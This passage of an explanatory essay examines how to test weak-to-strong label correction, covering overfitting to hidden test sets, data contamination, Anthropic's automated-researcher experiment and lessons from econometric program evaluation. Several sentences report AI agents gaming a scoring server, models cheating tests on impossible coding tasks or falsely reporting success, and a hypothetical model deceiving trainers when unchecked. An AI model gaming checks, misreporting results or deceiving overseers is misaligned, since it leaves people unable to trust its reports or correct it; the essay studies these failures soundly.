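Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes each, labeled them at random so that there was nothing to learn, and split them into a training set and a held-out set. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set but only 50% on fresh data. Each attribute it used had a small chance correlation with the held-out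 labels, and combining them inflated the held-out score. The same can happen to a researcher who makes hundreds of small changes to a correction method and keeps every change that slightly raises the score on the hidden answers.

### How much tuning inflates scores in practice

The inflation is often much smaller than this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on exam questions in mathematics and law. Depending on the subject and the search method, scores were on average 0.2 to 1.8 points higher when they chose and scored the best prompt on the same questions than when they chose it on half of the questions and scored it on the other half.

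Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. For up to several hundred rounds, the agents received scores from a validation set, which is held-out data used for tuning. On all eight tasks, the models' scores on another set, from which the agents got no feedback, stayed close to their validation scores. The agents did about as well when they were told only whether each new model beat the previous best.

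Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of successful strategies. A fresh agent could usually reproduce the result from a 32-token description, which is too short to hold much information about particular test answers.

But Bertran and colleagues' main experiments used validation sets of at least 5,000 cases, and a hidden set may have only a few hundred. Their agents also saw only validation scores, not the cases. When the researchers gave agents the cases and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, argues that using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final result inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer.

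More detailed feedback increases the risk. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), simulated attackers made thousands of submissions to four language-model benchmarks, each with several tasks. In one version, the scorer revealed a submission's results on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them. In the other, it revealed only new records in the overall score. The 90th-percentile gap between scores on the reused test set and on held-out data averaged 8.4 points in the first version and 4.1 in the second. The paper leaves open how often ordinary development, without deliberate attacks, runs into this problem. But separate scores for each difficulty band are also detailed feedback, so researchers shouldn't see them while still tuning, though they belong in the published results.

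### Test questions in the training data

The hidden answers may also have been in the strong model's training data, because many datasets with gold labels are public and language models train on huge amounts of web text.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, the first 60% of each of 500 problems from MATH. From this partial text, the model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for a Llama model of similar size were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model completed none and answered only 2% correctly.

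Memorised answers can make a useless method look good. Earlier studies had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even when their training rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on the MATH problems, then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

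A label correction that relies on the strong model could appear to fix weak labels when the model is only reproducing memorised answers. Comparing the result with the strong model's score before training won't always reveal this, because the model may start producing those answers only after some training.

Removing exact copies of the test questions from the training data isn't enough to prevent inflated scores. Spiesberger (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained models on reworded versions of test questions. At realistic rates of contamination, this raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on other questions from the same benchmark, but mostly didn't help on similar benchmarks. A hidden set can therefore give inflated scores even if the model was never trained on any of its questions.

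Leaks seem to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some public models, when shown a few questions from a test, write out other questions from it in full, with their answers. It proposes recalculating scores with every leaked question marked wrong, which is useful but covers only the leaks that someone has found.

### Nine agents and one test set

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 combined intensive tuning with a test on new data. Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about 4 billion parameters, and the weak labeller was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The test data included cases from the training data's sources and from two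 other collections.

Each agent worked in its own computing environment but shared findings and code with the others. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. The researchers removed all gold labels for the training and test cases from these environments, so the agents didn't even have a trusted set of easy cases. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which held the test labels and returned the PGR, the share of the performance gap recovered. The agents could submit predictions any number of times.

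Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000. In another run, agents without separate starting suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic's news post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents still reached almost three times the human result.

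The 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh chat data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions essentially made the test set a validation set. Some agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and the researchers disqualified those entries. The comparison with 0.23 is uneven too, because nine agents working in parallel could try many more ideas than two people with four methods.

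### What transferred and what didn't

A method that did well on the chat labels only by luck would have no advantage on other data. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods themselves.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about twice that of the human-tuned baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's answers from before training, and those answers were much weaker in coding than in mathematics.

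The 0.94 is good evidence that the best method's success on chat data wasn't mainly luck. But if the researchers used scores on the new test sets to choose the settings, these results are also somewhat inflated. Testing two methods on two datasets also gives only four results, which range from near-complete recovery to harm. Adding more test cases to each dataset would make those four numbers more precise, but wouldn't show whether results on a third dataset would be closer to those on mathematics or coding.

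The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, using data on which chat replies are more helpful. The method improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The news post calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the EM procedure, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that reached 0.97 would have performed.

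Wen and colleagues blame the strong model's weak margins, and suspect in the technical post that they failed to bring out what the model knew. They had only asked it to choose immediately between A and B, and letting it reason first might have worked better. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with, so a method transfers only if the new setting has the same features.

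### Shortcuts that survive a harder test

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right label but isn't what makes it right. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts from their data. In coding, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every difficulty level so that difficulty alone wouldn't predict the label. But the agents found other shortcuts. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so an agent could do well without using the weak labels. The researchers therefore ran the main search only on chat data and kept mathematics and coding for the transfer tests.

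Methods that took such shortcuts by exploiting patterns in the data still did well on harder tests. In coding, the training problems were easy to medium, while the harder test used medium-hard to very hard problems from the same collection. In mathematics, the harder test used AIME problems.

This is a serious problem for tests that hide gold labels by difficulty, because the easy and hard cases come from the same dataset, and the process that created it can leave the same pattern in both. Suppose a hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for patients who seem badly hurt, and the machine leaves a thin border around each image. Among both easy and hard cases, 80% of images with a border show a fracture and 80% of images without a border don't. A correction that learned to follow the border would be right on 80% of the hidden cases, compared with 66.7% for the correction in the earlier example,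 but it would be useless at a hospital without a portable machine.

The random-withholding control wouldn't catch this, because the border is just as useful when the trusted set includes hard cases. The method would score 80% in both versions of the test, which would normally count as successful extrapolation.

### Sealed scores, honest settings and new datasets

The simplest remedy is to freeze the method and score it only once. To compare several methods, the researcher can freeze a shortlist, use half of the hidden cases to choose a winner, and score that winner on the other half. In the example, the final score would then be based on 1,500 cases, and its standard error would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 points. That score would be a fair estimate for the chosen method. But a real user would have no gold labels on hard cases to guide the choice and might pick a worse method from the shortlist,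 so the results should also include the other methods' scores.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used several safeguards in a follow-up experiment. Agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. For each behaviour, the agents received scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark that the agents never saw, and kept a test based on simulated conversations for the end. Each agent also had to describe its method before seeing the result and couldn't change the description afterwards.

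For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark, but tuning on a single benchmark didn't produce a result that generalised. These experiments were in safety training, but the protections would work the same way in label correction. They don't remove every bias, and Chen and colleagues note that the score of the best of about 150 methods is still too high.

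If researchers need repeated feedback, the scorer can give them less information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder procedure reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Dwork and colleagues propose comparing each result on the training and held-out sets, and revealing the held-out result, with random noise added, only if the two clearly differ. This is less suitable for hidden hard cases because a method's scores on easy and hard cases will usually differ, so the scorer would soon use up the limited number of held-out results it can safely reveal. The scorer can also limit submissions, but Wen and colleagues found that this stopped the gaming only at very strict limits, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

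The researcher should choose settings using only data that a real user would have. One way is to run a smaller version of the test within the trusted set. In the example, the researcher could keep the easiest 5,000 of the 7,000 trusted cases as trusted, hide the answers to the other 2,000, find the settings that work best on those 2,000, and use them in the final run. Checking against these 2,000 answers many times doesn't leak anything about the real hidden set.

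However, settings that work on moderately hard cases may not suit the hardest ones. A real user would have to accept the resulting loss in performance, so the test should include it.

None of this removes a shortcut that runs through the whole dataset, so the researcher also needs to test the method, together with its rule for choosing settings, on a dataset that other people built from other sources. To avoid memorised answers, the questions should be newer than the models' training data or newly generated, like the arithmetic problems of Wu and colleagues. They also recommend testing more than one family of models. Wen and colleagues suggest using several domains during the search and entirely new datasets for the final test. A dataset is no longer new once its results have influenced the method, so a researcher who revises a method because it failed in coding needs a different dataset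 for the next test.

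## Why hidden hard cases differ from cases no one can label

Suppose a correction method has passed every test so far, including one on a dataset that other people built, and someone now wants to use it on a superhuman task, such as judging whether a million lines of AI-written code are safe to run. Burns and colleagues give code of that size as an example of work people won't be able to supervise reliably.

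Expecting the method to work there too means accepting four premises:

1. The weak labeller makes the same kinds of errors on the new task as on the hidden cases.
2. The strong model already holds the answers, as it did for the hidden cases.
3. Hard cases that someone could solve, and that have gold labels for that reason, resemble hard cases that nobody could solve.
4. Every case has a definite answer.

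Methods depend on these premises to different degrees. Gold loss correction mainly needs the labeller's errors to stay the same. The EM procedure weighs each weak label against the strong model's own answer, so it also needs the strong model to have some ability at the task.

### Errors that a strong model can copy

Many of the experiments described so far use a small model as the weak labeller, but on a superhuman task people would provide the labels. Burns and colleagues name this as one of two main differences between their experiments and the real problem. Future models will have had extensive training in predicting human writing, including its mistakes, whereas the models in the experiments had no such training in predicting the outputs of small models. Copying the labeller's errors may therefore do less harm in the experiments than on the real task.

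Training can favour a strong model that copies the weak labeller's errors over one that gives the true answers. Suppose the labeller errs on 40% of the hard cases, as in world B, and its errors follow a pattern. A strong model that has learned every true answer but not the pattern can do no better than give each true answer a 60% probability of being the weak label. Its average loss is then 0.67, barely below the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels equal probability. A model that has learned the pattern can predict every weak label, which brings the loss to zero. Gold loss correction doesn't solve this, even with the correct error rate, because the loss is then 0.67 for a model that gives the true answers but 0.51 for one that copies the labeller.

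Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding to every question a sentence that gave the weak labeller's answer, so copying it required no skill. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, an extra term that rewards a strong model for confidence in its own answers, the average PGR fell from about 80% to about 5%.

In another experiment, they controlled how well the strong classifier could copy the weak ones. They trained weak classifiers on some of the features that a language model computes for science questions, and gave the strong classifier all of the features. The strong classifier could therefore reproduce the weak ones exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the researchers replaced the weak classifiers' errors with the same number of random ones, the strong classifier became much more accurate than its labels. When they combined the two kinds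 of error, it removed the random errors but kept the weak classifiers' errors. This fits a theoretical framework by Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, which *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises as saying that a strong model improves on a weak one when it can't fit the weak one's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also compared sets of weak labels that had the same number of errors but on different questions. One set had its errors on the longest questions, one on the shortest, and one on the questions that a well-trained strong model answered most confidently. PGR varied widely between the sets. Strong models copied the errors on long questions especially fast, presumably because length is an easy pattern to learn. A method can therefore work with one weak labeller and fail with another that is equally accurate, so a test with a small model's labels may be a poor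 guide to how the method handles human labels.

A strong model that learned from human writing may also share many human misconceptions, and neither people nor the model can correct mistakes they both make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined whether the similarity between a weak and a strong model predicts how much the strong one gains, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on both accuracy and how well the two models' strengths complement each other.

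Tests with human labellers, such as the medical students who marked cell nuclei, remove part of the difference. But on a superhuman task, people would often be judging an AI system's work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training for human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. A student who misses a faint fracture, by contrast, is looking at an image that no one has optimised to hide it. The paper also predicts some mistakes that no person would make. For example, an AI agent might write a test of whether a model secretly pursues its own goals and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

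The data can change the labeller's errors too. According to *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), earlier work generally assumed clean data, whereas real weak labellers and real unlabelled data often have systematic biases, for example towards some demographic groups. In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, corrupting the photographs often made the strong model worse than its labeller. The premise that errors stay the same is therefore the least safe of the four. It is most plausible when the test uses the same kind of people and the same kind of work as the real labelling.

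### Answers that the strong model already holds

The hope behind weak-to-strong training is that the strong model already has the knowledge it needs, so the weak labels only have to elicit it, which means getting the model to use it in its answers. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked.

The second difference Burns and colleagues list is that people had already written down much of the knowledge their experiments elicited. Simple science questions like those they tested are very likely to appear in GPT-4's pretraining data, the text it first learned from. Nobody has written down the answers to superhuman tasks. A model might still work them out from other things it has learned, but Burns and colleagues expect such knowledge to be harder to elicit.

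The researchers made a first attempt to test this with images. The weak labeller was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right on 56.6% of photographs. The strong models were two versions of DINO, which learns from images without any labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier on DINO's features with AlexNet's labels. The smaller version reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on gold labels, and the larger one reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9%. The PGRs were 58% and 42%. So a strong model can surpass its labeller on a task even if it saw no labels in pretraining. But people chose the categories in this dataset and can recognise the objects, so the experiment doesn't show that weak labels can elicit knowledge that people lack.

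Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested how much depends on what the strong model learned in pretraining, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used 154 saved versions of one model with about 7 billion parameters and 317 of another, from successive points in pretraining. They trained each version on labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters, which judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. After this training, the earliest versions essentially failed to outperform the labeller. Results improved as pretraining continued, then levelled off.

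Yao and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could read the right answer from each version's internal activations. In one experiment, this measure explained about 90% of the variation in the final results. It would be a useful check before applying a correction, but the classifier needs gold labels, which no one has for a superhuman task. A theoretical paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), likewise treats the gain as coming from eliciting a feature learned in pretraining, with a limit on accuracy that depends partly on the weak model's errors.

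An experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a superhuman task. Models had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written and which a woman had written. The gold labels came from the bloggers' own reports. Five human annotators were right on 60% of a sample of 100 test pairs. A model trained on gold labels was right about 80% of the time, and so was a model trained with the paper's method, which uses no outside labels.

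The method searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D).

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both being labeled correct. The constant α sets the weight of P(D). The search starts with a few random labels, adds or changes one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the score. If the model clearly represents what distinguishes the two authors, labels that follow this distinction will predict one another well.

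The same method did no better than guessing on a task designed to defeat it. The researchers labeled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of each pair, but asked the model only which poem was better. The method failed because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun. The blog result is also uncertain, because the posts have been available to researchers since 2006 and may have been in the model's training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues couldn't inspect the pretraining data of the Llama models they used.

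Together, these experiments suggest that weak labels can elicit some knowledge that the labellers lack, provided the model already represents it clearly. They don't show which superhuman tasks meet that condition. A model that could flag the questions it can't answer would help, but the predictor that Lang and colleagues trained to do this generalized only partly to other subjects and difficulty levels.

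A model might also have an answer and not give it. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that pretrained models don't have long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. If a future model did, it might answer honestly when it expected people to check and dishonestly when it knew they couldn't. A hidden-answer test would then measure only the honest behaviour.

### Solved cases are a selected sample

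The 3,000 hidden cases in the running example have gold labels because specialists could supply them. Any cases the specialists gave up on never entered the dataset, so even the hardest band contains only cases that someone solved.

The correction did worse as these cases got harder, but this trend doesn't reliably predict whether it would do better or worse on unsolved cases. What is hard for people is often not hard for models, so some of the unsolved cases may be easy for the strong model.

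The selection can also hide a problem with how the strong model learns. In the account by Shin and colleagues, the strong model learns a hard pattern from cases that also contain an easy one. Specialists may have solved the hidden cases using signs that sometimes appear alongside a pattern students know. If the unsolved cases depend on a pattern that never appears alongside anything people recognise, the strong model gets no reliable labels for it, and success on the hidden cases wouldn't reveal this.

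Some gold labels don't depend on anyone solving the case. In the blog experiment, the bloggers knew who had written their posts, so the labels existed however badly other people guessed. Because human skill didn't determine which cases had labels, the experiment is better evidence than a set of exam questions. But such records exist only for certain kinds of facts. No record shows whether a million lines of code contain a flaw that nobody has found. When labels come from expert judgement, the premise that solved cases resemble unsolved ones is usually false to some degree, and the test can't measure how much the cases differ.

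### What ordinary test data leave out

Tests with gold labels cannot include questions without an answer, and they tend to be tidy in other ways. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built messier datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They studied methods for eliciting what a model knows using either no labels or labels only for a much easier task. They did not test label correction, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training.

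The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Some methods used prompts. In one, the model labelled some examples, its labels were included in the next prompt, and this was repeated several times. Other methods used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers ran the model on each claim twice, once followed by a word such as "true" and once by its opposite, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two versions. One kind of probe used a direction that gave the versions confident and opposite scores, and another used the direction in which they varied most. A third learned the direction from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

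| Feature of the data | Task | Model size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor endorses one of two solutions, chosen at random | School maths | 8 billion | Most methods lose more than 10 points of accuracy |
| One solution has extra punctuation | School maths | 8 billion | Most stay within 5 points |
| One solution is in a different tense | School maths | 8 billion | Most stay within 2 points |
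| Statements have a political leaning | Judging factual correctness | 8 billion | Nearly all methods follow the leaning more than the facts |
| Some comments are toxic | Detecting sexual content | 8 billion | All methods but one follow toxicity at least about as much |
| At least 99% of training cases are safe | Detecting malicious computer commands | Both | No ranking score above 0.75, with one exception |
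| Some claims have no objective answer | School maths mixed with political opinions | 70 billion | Relative confidence on maths below 60% for every method |

The first five rows concern features that are more salient than truth, meaning they stand out more strongly in the model's activations or predictions. The political statements show the effect most clearly. With a prompt about political leaning, every method followed that feature, as it should. With a prompt about whether the same statements were factually correct, all methods except combinations of one kind of probe still agreed more with the political labels. The researchers infer salience from how the methods behave and did not measure it separately, so it is a hypothesis about the cause.

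The commands test used 3,438 sequences of ten commands, about two thirds of them safe. The ranking score is the chance that a method rates a safe sequence above a malicious one. The exception in the table is the probe trained on number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data. It scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Imbalance didn't always do harm. In school maths, two kinds of probe did as well as on balanced data, or better, when every training solution was wrong, though they did much worse when every solution was right.

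The result for political opinions needs more caution. If G is the set of scores on maths and P the set of scores on opinions, relative confidence is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where μ is the average score. A method that separates right from wrong solutions and gives every opinion a middling score should come close to 100%. But the last term lowers the figure whenever the two averages differ. Suppose the variance is 1 on maths and 0.1 on opinions. Relative confidence is 91% if the averages are equal and 32% if they are 2 apart, although the opinions receive equally uniform scores in both cases. A low figure can therefore mean that a method has merely told the two datasets apart, and Canavan and colleagues found that one of their probes had done this. The repeated-prompting method, by contrast, really was overconfident about opinions.

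They also tried combining many probes, and combining label-free training with labels from an easier task. Both remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. The methods also had help that a real user wouldn't have. For the label-free probes, for example, the researchers used gold labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

What carries over to label correction depends on where a method gets its information. The EM procedure relies on the strong model's answers, so if those answers follow a professor's opinion, the procedure will treat correct weak labels that contradict the professor as likely errors. Gold loss correction doesn't use the strong model's untrained answers in this way. But if human labellers also defer to professors, their errors will follow a pattern that the strong model can easily learn.

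The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues treats the highest-scoring half of each training batch as yeses, which suited their experiments because they had balanced the classes. In a batch of 100 command sequences with only one malicious, it would push the model to call 50 of them malicious. For unbalanced classes, Burns and colleagues recommend taking the share of yeses from the weak labels. That would be much better, but a weak labeller that mislabels 5% of malicious sequences and 5% of harmless ones would still flag about 6 in 100.

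Questions without an answer are harder to deal with. An ordinary hidden set contains none, so a method that confidently labels every case isn't penalized for being unable to abstain. Models already handle impossible tasks badly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. Questions about whether a program contains a certain kind of flaw may all have answers, but many questions about whether a policy is wise or a line of research is promising probably don't. People may not know in advance which questions have answers.

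### Whether generalization can be measured at all

All four premises concern cases whose answers nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this makes the problem more than a shortage of good tests. They write about using AI agents to do alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Much of this research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

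They argue that nobody can directly measure generalization to such a task. People can't train an agent directly on the task, because their approval doesn't show that the work is correct. People can instead train it on a related task that is easier to check, and hope that the skill transfers. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it can then design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. But to find out whether the skill transferred, someone would have to judge the agent's experiment, which people can't do reliably.

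The argument also applies to label correction. A score on hidden cases measures performance only on those cases, however many there are, and not on cases without gold labels. Li and Cai prove something similar for linear models. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, the same weak labels and the same trained model, which differ only in the true answers. In one world, the weak labels have an average squared error of 3.25 and the trained model 4.25, so training on them did harm. In the other, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so training helped. Any procedure that judges whether training helped without using gold labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A limited number of gold labels can settle whether training helped, but they have to come from the task itself.

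Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to address this problem. One is to understand generalization well enough to predict it without scoring the true task. The other is to make people better at judging the task, for example by having AI systems break it into parts that are easier to check. They consider both to be open problems.

I find the argument convincing as far as it goes, which is direct measurement.

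It doesn't rule out indirect evidence. Bowkis and colleagues themselves propose research on tasks with known answers, such as tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or research problems that people solved after a model's training data ended. They would use these tasks to develop and compare methods, a more modest aim than showing that a method will work where nobody can check.

### Refuting, ranking, explaining and certifying

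Hidden-answer tests are most useful when a method fails. A claim that a correction repairs labels on hard cases in general is false if the correction damages labels on a fair set of hidden cases. The two differences that Burns and colleagues list make a failure stronger evidence, because both probably make the tests easier than the real task. A method that copies a small model's errors will probably also copy human errors that the strong model can predict even better.

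A failure can still mislead if the strong model in the test was too weak to know the answers. On questions about common misconceptions, the label-free method of Wen, Ankner and colleagues did moderately worse than training on gold labels with an 8-billion-parameter model, but about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. Someone who tested only the smaller model might have dropped a method that improves with scale. So although one failure can refute a general claim, rejecting a method altogether requires failures with several strong models.

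Rankings are less dependable. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller strong models, but much better when the strong model was far larger than the weak one. When they made copying trivial, the confidence loss's lead shrank from about 60 points of PGR to about 4, with a stated uncertainty of 11. A ranking carries over only if the differences between the test and the real task affect the methods similarly. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the best method is worth using. Li and Cai prove, for one class of linear models, that the information needed to choose between weak labellers is separate from that needed to tell whether training on their labels helps at all. Still, someone who has to choose a method is better off with a ranking from a similar task than with none.

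Researchers can also use the tests to explain why a method works, because they know the answers and can change one condition at a time. In this way, Burns and colleagues found that where errors occur matters as well as how many there are, and Canavan and colleagues found that a professor's opinion can pull a model away from the truth. Burns and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses will require this kind of understanding, and that good benchmark scores alone won't justify enough trust.

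Some of these explanations lead to checks that need no gold labels. On a superhuman task, researchers can measure how often the trained model agrees with its weak labeller. A model that always agrees has corrected none of the labeller's errors. They can also add a professor's opinion to the unlabelled questions and count how many of the model's answers change. If many do, the answers can't be trusted. A model can pass both checks and still give wrong answers.

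Hidden-answer tests are weakest when used to certify a method for a superhuman task. Suppose we think a method has a 50% chance of working on the real task. A method that would work there passes the hidden-answer test 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't still passes 60% of the time because the test is easier than the real task. A pass then raises the probability that the method works from 50% to 60%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. The 60% pass rate for methods that don't work is invented, and nobody can measure it without gold labels for the real task.

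More tests help only if they can fail for different reasons. If ten tests were independent, passing all of them would raise the probability to about 98%. But if all ten use small models as labellers and questions that experts have solved, a method that exploits those features may pass them all. In the worst case, ten passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 60%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments can make the same mistake by treating ten papers that share a hidden assumption as ten independent pieces of evidence.

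## What hidden-outcome tests have shown in economics, lending and courts

Other fields faced missing answers long before anyone trained strong models on weak labels. Economists can't observe what people in a job-training program would have earned without it. Banks don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, and courts don't learn whether detained defendants would have appeared for trial. Researchers in all three fields estimate these missing outcomes statistically, and some have found data that include them or good substitutes.

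### Job training

In the mid-1970s, an American program called National Supported Work gave temporary jobs to people who had little chance of finding one, such as women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. It randomly assigned qualified applicants to a job or to a control group that got no help. Because the two groups were alike at the start, the control group's later earnings show what the trainees would have earned without the program. Comparing the two groups' earnings, LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, estimated that the program raised yearly earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women.

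LaLonde then set the control group aside and tried to get the same answers without it, as economists usually have to. He drew replacement comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). In 1975, before the program, the PSID men earned about $19,100 on average and the CPS men about $13,700, compared with $3,100 for the trainees.

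| Method | Real control group | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjust for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Compare growth in earnings | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Adjust for everything on record | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |
| Selection model | $889 | −$667 | $213 |

The selection model adds an equation for who joins the program. This equation is meant to correct for unrecorded traits, such as motivation, that affect both joining and earnings.

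The choice of method hardly mattered with the real control group, but with the surveys most methods gave negative estimates of the program's effect on the men's earnings. The benchmark of $886 has a standard error of $476, so chance could explain some of the smaller misses but not the larger ones. Comparing growth in earnings came closest, but also adjusting for age changed its estimates to −$749 and $195. An economist without the control group would also have had good reasons to distrust that method. The trainees were younger and their earnings had dipped just before they joined, so their earnings would probably have grown faster even without the program.

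Economists can partly check a method without a control group by applying it to earnings from before the program, when the true effect must be zero. This is somewhat like testing a label correction on the trusted set. In LaLonde's data, the check did not reliably show which estimates were accurate. For women, one estimate was within $19 of the benchmark, but its method failed the check by about $1,500. Another estimate used a comparison group of women who had been on welfare in 1975 and had no job in 1976. These women closely resembled the trainees, and the method passed the check, but the estimate was about $2,100 too high. LaLonde concluded that existing evaluations of training programs could contain large biases of unknown size.

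### A success that didn't carry over

Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees, according to *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024). These men had done worse before the program and gained more from it, so the benchmark rose to $1,794.

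Dehejia and Wahba then estimated a propensity score for each man, which is the probability that someone with his characteristics is a trainee rather than a comparison-group member. They discarded survey men who scored lower than every trainee and compared the rest with trainees who had similar scores. The results were close to the benchmark. They attributed this to using only the survey men who were comparable with the trainees.

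Economists say there is overlap when every kind of trainee has counterparts in the comparison group. LaLonde's regressions could produce an estimate without overlap because they assumed a straight-line relationship and extended it to people unlike any in the data.

Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with ten methods, from a simple difference in averages to recent machine learning. They also trimmed the samples by dropping trainees and survey men who had no close counterparts. On Dehejia and Wahba's men with the CPS comparison group, the trimmed estimates all centred on the benchmark. With PSID men, the untrimmed estimates for most methods ranged from $4 to $2,420. Trimming brought them closer together but made them all negative, while the benchmark for the remaining men was $306. The standard errors were too large to rule out chance.

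On LaLonde's original male sample, the methods again mostly agreed with one another once there was enough overlap, but most estimates were negative and didn't match the benchmark. Smith and Todd had reported similar patterns in 2001 and 2005. For women, many modern methods came close to the benchmark with PSID data, though often with large standard errors.

So the 1999 success depended on one subset of the men, and to some extent on one survey. Imbens and Xu call that combination an apparent outlier. Most later studies of new methods have used it, and Imbens and Xu think its good results may have given researchers false confidence. Tests of label correction could also give false confidence if everyone used the same hidden set.

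Even the successful combination showed warning signs. When Imbens and Xu applied the methods to 1975 earnings, before the program had started, the survey data still produced a large negative effect, and trimming didn't remove it. This suggests that trainees differed from survey men in ways the other recorded characteristics didn't capture. Matching the benchmark therefore didn't show that the method's main assumption, unconfoundedness, was true. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, being a trainee is unrelated to what someone would have earned without the program.

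In the untrimmed CPS data, the average effect was about right, but the estimates for different kinds of trainee had large errors. They ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data. A correction could likewise get the overall error rate on hard cases right but be wrong about which labels to change.

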